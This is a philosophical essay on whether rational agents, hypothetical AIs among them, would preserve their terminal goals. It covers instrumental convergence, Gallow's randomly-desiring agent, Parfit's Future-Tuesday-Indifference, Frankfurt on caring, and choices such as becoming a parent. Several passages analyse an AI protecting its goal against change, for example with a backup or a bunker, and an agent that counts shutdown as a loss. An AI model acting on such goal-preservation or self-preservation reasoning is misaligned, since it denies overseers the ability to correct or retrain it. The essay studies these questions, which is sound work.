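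But an agent that tried to minimise such failures would have a reason to abandon every goal that might fail, which is nearly all of them. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the AI's machine will break tomorrow, so that it fails to make any paperclips. The AI can expect 0.1 failures if it keeps its goal and none if it drops all its goals. Southan and colleagues claim only that abandoning a goal is permissible, so they can't treat failures as something an agent should minimise. They have to treat means-rationality as a rule that the agent mustn't break, and such a rule doesn't determine which of two permissible options Ronya should choose.

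In decision theory, her preferences determine it. On Monday she can compare a future in which she eats the cake with one in which she doesn't. If she prefers the first and her choice makes no other difference, then abandoning her goal means choosing the option she likes less. Expected utility theory forbids this when she chooses, without any rule about what counts as failing later. The core inequality and Everitt and colleagues' theorem are both about agents that score every future with their present utility function, so the timing problem doesn't affect them.

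Much of the dispute is about what "goal" means. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, describes the case in which "goal" means "utility function". The standard argument then applies, so either Ronya made a mistake or her goal wasn't what we thought. If a goal is just an intention, she could drop it without either being true.

But Marian still intends to paint the wall when she decides not to press the button, so her case is a problem for Southan and colleagues even if goals are intentions. We also don't know which kind of goal a future AI will have. In the online discussion, Southan found it plausible that developers will build AIs that judge the future by their present values, partly because humans roughly do this. But an argument that relies on this prediction covers fewer agents than Omohundro and Bostrom wanted, since they hoped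 to cover superintelligences radically unlike anything we know.

### How strong the reason is

An agent that judges by its present values may still have only a weak reason to keep a particular goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines: that something would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

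In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies similar reasoning to survival. Staying switched on might serve one of an AI's goals but conflict with another, such as respect for what humans want. Keeping a goal can create the same kind of conflict. Suppose an AI's utility function gives 1 for each paperclip and 20 if its owners get what they want, and the owners want it to stop caring about paperclips. If the change would mean 15 fewer paperclips, the AI gains 20 − 15 = 5 by allowing it. This is one of the exceptions in which other people have preferences about the agent's values. The standard argument can give an agent reason to keep its utility function as a whole without giving it reason to keep every goal in it.

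Whether there is any reason at all depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Sharadin shows in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that this is harder to define than it looks. The natural definition is that the action makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison, and doing nothing can't always be that baseline. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing further. Doing nothing is then the only way he can promote his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would.

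We might instead compare Artie's chance of success after the action with his chance just before it. Suppose he has the job and now wants tenure. His chance is 0.95 if he publishes regularly, 0.75 if he publishes sporadically, and 0.001 if he never publishes. The probabilities that he will choose these plans are 0.88, 0.1 and 0.02, so his overall chance is

0.88 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911

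By this standard, publishing sporadically works against his goal, because 0.75 is less than 0.911. But it would obviously do something to help him get tenure. Sharadin's solution is to name the alternative each time. Publishing sporadically promotes his goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

Sharadin uses this to criticise the claim that almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Such an agent would usually do better with extreme resources than with none, but it will rarely have to choose between the two, and it may have no reason to prefer extreme resources to moderate ones. If all you want is to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a million dollars is no more useful than one dollar. Similarly, almost whatever Brett wants, he would do better to cook and eat people than to cook and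 eat poison, but this gives us a reason to fear him only if those are likely to be his only options.

This criticism does less damage to the argument for keeping one's goals, which usually does involve a choice between two options, keeping a goal and losing it. But it matters when an agent can choose how thoroughly to protect its goal. Suppose the paperclip AI will make 100 paperclips if its goal survives and 5 if an accident scrambles it, before subtracting the cost of protection:

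| Protection | Cost in paperclips | Chance that the goal survives | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.99 | 99.05 |
| A backup copy | 0.1 | 0.999 | 99.81 |
| A fortified bunker | 5 | 0.9999 | 94.99 |

Building the bunker would be far better than certainly losing the goal, which would leave the AI with 5 paperclips, but it is worse than making a backup, or even than doing nothing. If the AI could make a million paperclips instead of 100, the bunker would save about 900 more on average than the backup and would easily be worth building. So how strong a reason an agent has to protect its goal depends a good deal on what the goal is.

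Sharadin also discusses an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better. If someone wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, the world fits her goal better when she has counted 99 per cent than when she has counted half. Once she has counted half, she could also get a perfect fit by changing her goal to counting half the sand. But that wouldn't promote her original goal, because the account is about changing the world to fit the goal. People should change a belief, by contrast, when it doesn't fit the world.

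In these arguments, Sharadin mostly asks only whether such reasons exist, but thinks that they are probably very weak if they do.

### Desires picked at random

Since we may not know what an AI wants, Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to study a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose basic desires are picked at random. Gallow finds that instrumental rationality biases Sia towards keeping those desires but doesn't guarantee that Sia will keep them. It also biases Sia towards choices that leave less to chance and those that leave more options open later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources as such.

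An example shows why there may be a bias without a guarantee. Suppose Sia's utility for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Tomorrow she will choose between outcomes A and B. If she keeps her desires, she will choose the one she now prefers, which has an average utility of 2/3. If someone replaces her desires with new random ones, she is equally likely to choose either outcome, and the average utility by her current desires is 1/2. By the core inequality, she never does worse by keeping her desires.

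Suppose that the outcomes on offer also depend on whether she keeps her desires. She will choose between A and B if she keeps them, and between C and D if she accepts new ones. She should keep her desires if the better of A and B is worth more to her than the average of C and D. The chance of this is 17/24, or about 71 per cent. An agent whose desires we knew nothing about would therefore probably refuse the change, but would accept it about 29 per cent of the time.

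*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) distinguishes these kinds of tendency. It calls an instrumental goal strictly convergent if a randomly generated agent is more likely than not to choose it over the alternative, and absolutely convergent if the agent is almost certain to. These definitions apply to any way of generating the agent's utility function, so one example can't establish either kind of convergence, but a tendency of 71 per cent is too weak to be absolute.

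Gallow's result doesn't resolve the timing problem, because Sia judges her options by the desires she has when she chooses. It also gives only the odds for an agent whose desires we don't know. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which is about human power to override an AI, treats such odds as supporting evidence and argues from the goal itself. If a goal takes time to achieve, an agent that is shut down early achieves less of it. A separate premise is that the agent counts this as a loss. The argument for keeping one's goals needs a similar premise, because Ronya could know on Monday that she will turn down the cake and still not count that as a loss.

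## Whether terminal values can be chosen or revised for reasons

Ronya gave up her goal for no particular reason, but people who change their ends often think they have a reason, such as realizing that the old end wasn't worth pursuing. The standard argument doesn't account for such reasons, because it takes the agent's terminal values as given and evaluates options only by how well they serve those values. If there can be reasons for or against the values themselves, an agent might have a good reason to give up a value even though doing so would be a loss by its present values.

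### Hume's case for taking ends as given

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gives the classic defence of taking ends as given in *Of the influencing motives of the will*. He argues that reason can never oppose a desire, or "passion", because reason alone doesn't move anyone to act. Reasoning can discover what causes what, but a causal link doesn't matter to someone who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and without some such desire the total wouldn't matter to him. Only another motive can oppose a desire, so reason can't do so if it can't supply a motive.

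Hume also argues that a passion can't be false. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but he thinks anger represents nothing and is simply a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. This seems wrong about anger, which is usually about something. But Hume's conclusion about ends still holds, because a wish for the world to be different isn't false just because the world hasn't changed.

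Hume allows that we can loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief that something exists or when it leads someone to choose means that won't work. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop longing for it once he learns that it isn't. Even then, Hume thinks the man's judgement is at fault, not his passion. Someone who makes neither mistake can prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without being unreasonable.

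In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, a later work, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If Hume then asks why he hates pain, the man has no further answer. Hume concludes that reason can never account for people's ultimate ends.

Most people still condemn a man who would let the world be destroyed to save his finger from a scratch. Hume would say that this condemnation is another passion. Passions such as kindness to children, benevolence and the love of life are often so calm that people mistake them for reason. If he is right, new information can change only an agent's instrumental values, and the terminal ones can safely be taken as given in the standard argument.

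### The man who does not care about Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known challenge to this view is the example of a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference", in a passage from *Reasons and Persons* that Bostrom quotes. The man cares equally about the pleasures and pains of every future day, except that he doesn't care at all about those on future Tuesdays. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, and when one arrives, he minds what happens to him as much as anyone would.

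Suppose a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays has to choose on Monday between an agonising operation on Tuesday and a slightly uncomfortable one on Wednesday. Most people would score the agony at −100 and the discomfort at −1, but he scores the agony at 0 and the discomfort at −1, so he chooses the operation on Tuesday.

He has made neither of Hume's two mistakes, yet he seems irrational, and Parfit argued that he is. According to Parfit (2001), facts give us reasons, while the rationality of what we want and do depends on our beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to. But the man facing the operation knows exactly how it will feel. If the awfulness of agony is a reason to avoid it on any day, he knows all he needs to and still ignores that reason.

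A follower of Hume will ask why future agony should give him a reason on Monday if he doesn't care about it that day. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* raises the same question about people who smoke or go without health insurance. Most of us think these people have a reason now to protect their future selves, but it is harder to explain where that reason comes from if they truly don't care about those future selves.

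The example also bears on goal preservation. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's point that if the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. On Monday he wants the operation to go ahead, and on Tuesday he will want to cancel it. By his Monday values, he should pay a non-refundable deposit or lock himself in the hospital. He would be binding himself as Strotz's savers do, but for an end that almost nobody thinks worth protecting.

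Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means, and a man who doesn't care about Tuesdays could be excellent at all three. He could find the best surgeon, foresee his own change of heart and arrange the deposit. Some philosophers use "rational" in a more demanding sense that includes responding to whatever reasons there really are. Bostrom claims that an agent can lack this kind of rationality and still be very capable. Capability is what matters when predicting what a powerful machine will do.

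The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, applies a third view to Hume's example of the finger. He agrees with Hume that the man has made no error of logic, but he thinks we would rightly call him crazy. The man can make a choice that the rest of us could not bring ourselves to make under any circumstances, which Frankfurt calls "volitional" irrationality, a defect of the will. Such a person hasn't overlooked or miscalculated anything, so we couldn't reason him out of it. Frankfurt's view and Bostrom's lead to much the same predictions about what he will do.

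### If an end can be mistaken

Suppose Parfit is right, and on Monday someone offers the man a pill that would make him care about Tuesdays. If he takes it, he will move the operation to Wednesday, which scores −1 by his present values. If he refuses, he will have the operation on Tuesday, which scores 0. So he refuses. Late on Tuesday, just after the agony, he would refuse again, because the pill could only help with future Tuesdays.

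By the standard argument, an agent should protect its end even if that end is mistaken. The mistake can make a difference to the agent only if the agent can recognise it and is moved by recognising it. Bostrom doubts that intelligence guarantees either. A very capable agent might lack the faculty needed to grasp such facts, or it might grasp them but have other desires strong enough to override them. And if Hume is right that beliefs alone can't motivate, the agent might accept that its end is worthless and carry on as before.

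We can imagine the man becoming convinced that Tuesday's pain matters, and the result depends on how he is built:

- If his utility function gives no weight to what matters, only to his own pains and pleasures on the days he cares about, his new belief changes none of his scores. He still refuses the pill.
- If he already gives, say, 5 to doing what he has most reason to do, taking the pill is worth 5 − 1 = 4 and he takes it. His old values approve the change, much as they would for an agent that is unsure what it values and learns more.
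- If becoming convinced simply makes him care, he changes without choosing to, and no calculation approves or forbids it.

The last case is a real exception, because the reasons that changed the man's terminal value did not depend on his old ones. The standard argument still applies before the change. If he suspects on Monday that reading Parfit would make him care about Tuesdays, his values on Monday give him a reason not to open the book. A critic who thinks terminal values can be mistaken can accept this reasoning and still say that the man ought to read the book, because the reasoning shows only what would serve his present values.

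### Ends adopted in order to have ends

Many people choose an end without discovering that their old ones were wrong. In *Choosing Ends* (2008, first published in 1994), Schmidtz describes a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to do something, so she decides to become a surgeon. Later she pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her original goal of settling on a career a "maieutic" end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends.

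Schmidtz answers the objection that surgery is only a means for Kate if she took it up in order to have a career. He argues that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. An academic might encourage his own love of writing because it will help him get a job, and still want to write after he retires. If Kate wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to be one once she stopped wanting prestige. But choosing surgery fulfills her wish to settle on a career, so she doesn't go on pursuing that wish at work.

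Schmidtz also imagines that Kate once wanted someone to love, married, and then lost her husband in a car accident. She can't simply look for somebody else, because he had become important to her as the particular person he was. If her devotion had been only a way of having someone to live for, it should have ended when his death meant it no longer served that purpose.

The standard argument applies to teenage Kate in the same way as to the man who wanted to become compassionate. She already wants work she cares about for its own sake, so gaining a new value would serve her old ones, and she couldn't satisfy those by doing the same operations without caring about the work.

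Schmidtz similarly writes that reflective people realise their preferences will change and that some changes will serve their current ends better than others. Kate's case is a counterexample only to the strong claim that a rational agent would never want a new terminal value.

Her old values don't fully determine which new end she should adopt, though. Schmidtz suggests rough tests. The work should give her a sense of competence, which rules out jazz guitar for Kate, who loves playing it but whose friends find her playing intolerable. It should also be hard enough to hold her interest, since people who build model ships would lose interest if a ship took only a moment to assemble. If several careers do equally well on these tests, she can reasonably pick one and hope to grow into it. Two girls with the same values at sixteen could therefore have very different ones at forty, without either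 having made a mistake.

A person's later satisfaction with an end is a poor guide to whether it was a good choice. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because his ability to care about anything else is withering away. He may be as satisfied as he can be, but a different choice might have left him capable of more satisfaction.

Schmidtz goes further and argues that none of a person's ends has to remain simply given. Someone may begin with a bare instinct to survive, look for things to live for because they strengthen her will to live, and end up wanting to survive for the sake of those things. Every end then has some support from another. He compares the original instinct to a launching pad, which is no longer needed once the rocket has left it.

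Hume could accept nearly all of this. The circle still starts from a desire that nobody reached by reasoning, and Schmidtz grants that someone with no desire to live would need some other desire to get started. All the reasoning after that is about means. Schmidtz says explicitly that he is defending final ends as rational choices, not as rational in themselves. A person who lived for collecting bottle tops, or for revenge, could complete the same kind of circle.

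### What final ends are useful for

Frankfurt thinks that everyone has use for final ends, not just Kate, with her wish for something to care about. *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992) sets out the familiar picture, in which a thing is useful because it leads to some desirable end outside itself, and final ends are what useful things ultimately lead to. But having final ends can also be useful, since without them a person would have nothing worth doing.

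Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, examines how Frankfurt developed this idea in a later book. Someone who wanted everything only for the sake of something else would always be preparing and never achieve anything, and in time she would lose interest. The value of an end to the person who has it can also differ from the value of what it brings about. In a passage that Schmidtz quotes, Frankfurt thinks a life devoted to a smaller good that takes complex and varied work would be more meaningful than one devoted to producing a great benefit by pressing a button.

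Moran doubts that final ends can do as much as Frankfurt claims. Parents and musicians never finish what they are doing, yet their lives needn't feel empty. It is also hard to describe anyone who values nothing for its own sake, so we can't easily say that such a life would be bad. Many final ends are also minor. A man may play tennis for its own sake and still play half-heartedly, or lose interest after a year. Frankfurt's account needs large, lasting commitments to unify a life, and Moran thinks Frankfurt hasn't shown that a good life requires them.

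Even if Frankfurt is right, he has given people a reason to have some final ends, which is different from a reason to keep the ones they have. A man whose only passion is a football club that has just gone bankrupt might do well to find another passion. His reason would come from things he already wants, such as avoiding boredom. Frankfurt counts avoiding boredom among the things people can't help caring about, along with staying alive, staying healthy and having some contact with others.

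Frankfurt's account of caring gives more support for keeping particular ends. His 2004 lectures distinguish caring about something from merely wanting it. A man may want to flick away a crumb but not mind if the desire vanishes first. When he cares about something, he also wants to go on wanting it, at least until he has achieved it, and he will try to revive the desire if it fades. Schmidtz makes a similar contrast with Ulysses and the Sirens. If Ulysses expects their song to take away his desire for broccoli, he plans to eat something else, but if he expects it to take away his desire to survive, he has himself tied to the mast.

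Ronya seems to want cake the way Ulysses wants broccoli, which may be why her change of mind looks harmless. If she instead cares about cake in Frankfurt's sense, then on Monday she wanted to keep her goal, and she acted against that wish when she dropped it. On this account, caring about a goal includes wanting to keep it, so goal preservation needs no argument from consequences. The account also gives Gandhi a reason to refuse the pill on his island, where the standard argument gave him none. But it applies only to agents that care in this way, and a machine could pursue a goal without wanting to keep it.

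The form of caring that Frankfurt calls love also casts doubt on premise 2, which requires that keeping and changing one's values both be possible actions. We can't love someone, or stop loving them, just by deciding to, though we can sometimes make either more likely, for example by moving to another city. So people have some choice about their deepest ends, but it is slow and unreliable, very different from a program selecting its next utility function.

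### Starting from what one already cares about

Frankfurt also defends a version of judging by present values. He argues that something is important only if it makes an important difference, so we can't tell whether it is important without already knowing which differences are important. He sees no way to stop this regress except to start from what a person actually cares about. Someone who tried to set aside all his commitments and ask neutrally what he should care about couldn't begin.

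Moran accepts that the inquiry has to start there but denies that it has to end there. A scientist also starts with beliefs and standards, and may end up rejecting some of them. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* draws on Aristotle to describe how this might work for ends. On this account, a person makes a vague end more specific by looking for the version that fits best with all her other ends.

Suppose a woman wants to be both loyal to her friends and honest, and a friend asks her to lie to the police for him. She may decide that the loyalty she wants was never the kind that involves lying for people. If she had thought of loyalty as unconditional, this is a real revision, and her reason for it comes from her other values. She therefore approves of changing one of her values on the basis of her present values as a whole.

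People have plenty of room for this because their ends are vague and often conflict. Bostrom suggests that some people may want to change their final goals to reduce such inconsistencies. An agent with a complete utility function has no such room, because its function already assigns a number to every combination of loyalty and honesty, leaving no conflict to resolve. The standard argument for keeping terminal values is therefore stronger for such an agent than for people.

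### Deciding to have a child

Becoming a parent is a familiar way of knowingly acquiring a terminal value. In Bostrom's example, a person decides to have a child and predicts that they will come to value the child for its own sake. When they decide, they may not particularly value the future child or even like children.

Bostrom gives two explanations of why a person might choose to become a parent based on their present values, even though doing so would change their goals. They may already want to become someone who cares about another individual for that individual's own sake. Or they may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which may require the change in their goals.

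These explanations predict different choices. Imagine that a woman could have the whole experience of raising a child, do it well, and never come to love the child for its own sake. This would be useless to her if she wanted to become someone who loves, but she might be just as happy with it if she wanted only the experiences and the role. In real life she can't have the love and the experiences separately, so we can't tell from her decision alone which explanation is true, and perhaps she can't either.

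Both explanations work only if she now wants something that parenthood will provide. Suppose the experiences and role are worth 3 to her, becoming a loving parent is worth 6, and the lost sleep, money and freedom count for −7. Having the child is then worth 3 + 6 − 7 = 2, and she should go ahead. If becoming a loving parent were worth 0 to her, the total would be −4. Any delight she expected to feel afterwards would count only if she gave weight to her future values, as Pettigrew recommends, or if she already valued her own future happiness.

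She also can't settle the matter by judging how valuable the child will be. Frankfurt thinks children become valuable to their parents because the parents love them, and that this love doesn't usually come from noticing something exceptional about the children. Before she has the child, she doesn't have the love that will later give her most of her reasons.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Bostrom's explanations assume that the woman can assign a utility to being a parent. Paul argues that she can't know what being a parent will be like for her until she has had a child, and that this is exactly what many people try to imagine when they decide. Having the child may also change what she cares about. If she wants to choose by how each life would feel to her, she can't assign the utilities, so she can't compare the expected utilities.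 Paul allows that she could choose on other grounds, such as wanting to find out what it is like and who she would become.

Pettigrew defends the reply that she can treat her ignorance like any other uncertainty. She may not know whether parenthood will suit her, but she can estimate the odds, partly from the experience of people like her. Suppose she thinks parenthood has a 0.7 chance of being worth 8 to her and a 0.3 chance of being worth −6. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−6) = 3.8, so if staying childless is worth 2, she should have the child. If the odds were even, the expected utility of parenthood would be only 1, and she should stay childless.

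Paul worries partly that this would mean deciding one of the most personal questions in her life from other people's reports, when she wanted to decide it from her own point of view. That seems a real drawback, but people already accept it when they choose a career or a country to live in. The reply works well for the problem of not knowing what parenthood would be like. It helps less with the problem that parenthood would change her values, because someone still has to say whether the 8 measures how parenthood would score by her values now or by the values it would give her, and more information about parenthood wouldn't settle that.

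### Keeping values one cannot list

All these calculations assume that we know our terminal values. Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, thinks we don't. Nobody can fully list what they value and what each value derives from, and we probably don't even store a record of how we acquired our values. We can learn something by asking ourselves what we would do in various dilemmas, but he calls this work "error-prone", since the dilemmas can mislead us and the arguments we build on them have gaps.

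Frankfurt points out that someone may decide an act is right, or even required, and then find when the moment comes that he can't go through with it. This inability is another source of evidence, because it shows him something about what he cares about that he hadn't learned from his own judgement.

For someone in this position, "keep your terminal values" could mean keeping the list she would write down today, which would be a bad policy. Suppose she lists ten values, and each has an independent 0.9 chance of being right. The chance that they are all right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If she bound herself to the list, she would probably be protecting at least one thing that she doesn't value, or wants only as a means. Bostrom thinks this may be why people so often seem happy to let their values drift, since they want to be able to revise their beliefs about their values as they learn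 more.

It could also mean keeping whatever her values really are, listed or not. She can do this to some extent without a full list. She can refuse Gandhi's pill because she knows it would change how she feels about killing, and she can be wary of any drug or cult whose effects on her she can't predict.

Slow changes are harder to judge, because losing a value can feel the same as discovering that one never had it. Suppose a lawyer finds at forty that she no longer cares about the law. She may have once loved it for its own sake and changed, or she may only ever have wanted the approval of her father, who has since died. If she has changed, leaving the law would be a loss by the values she had at twenty-five. If she wanted only his approval, she would lose nothing by leaving, and a younger self who had bound her to the profession would have been protecting only a means to that approval.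 To find out which is true, she would have to look for evidence from before she stopped caring, such as whether she used to read about old cases on holiday, when her father would never have known.
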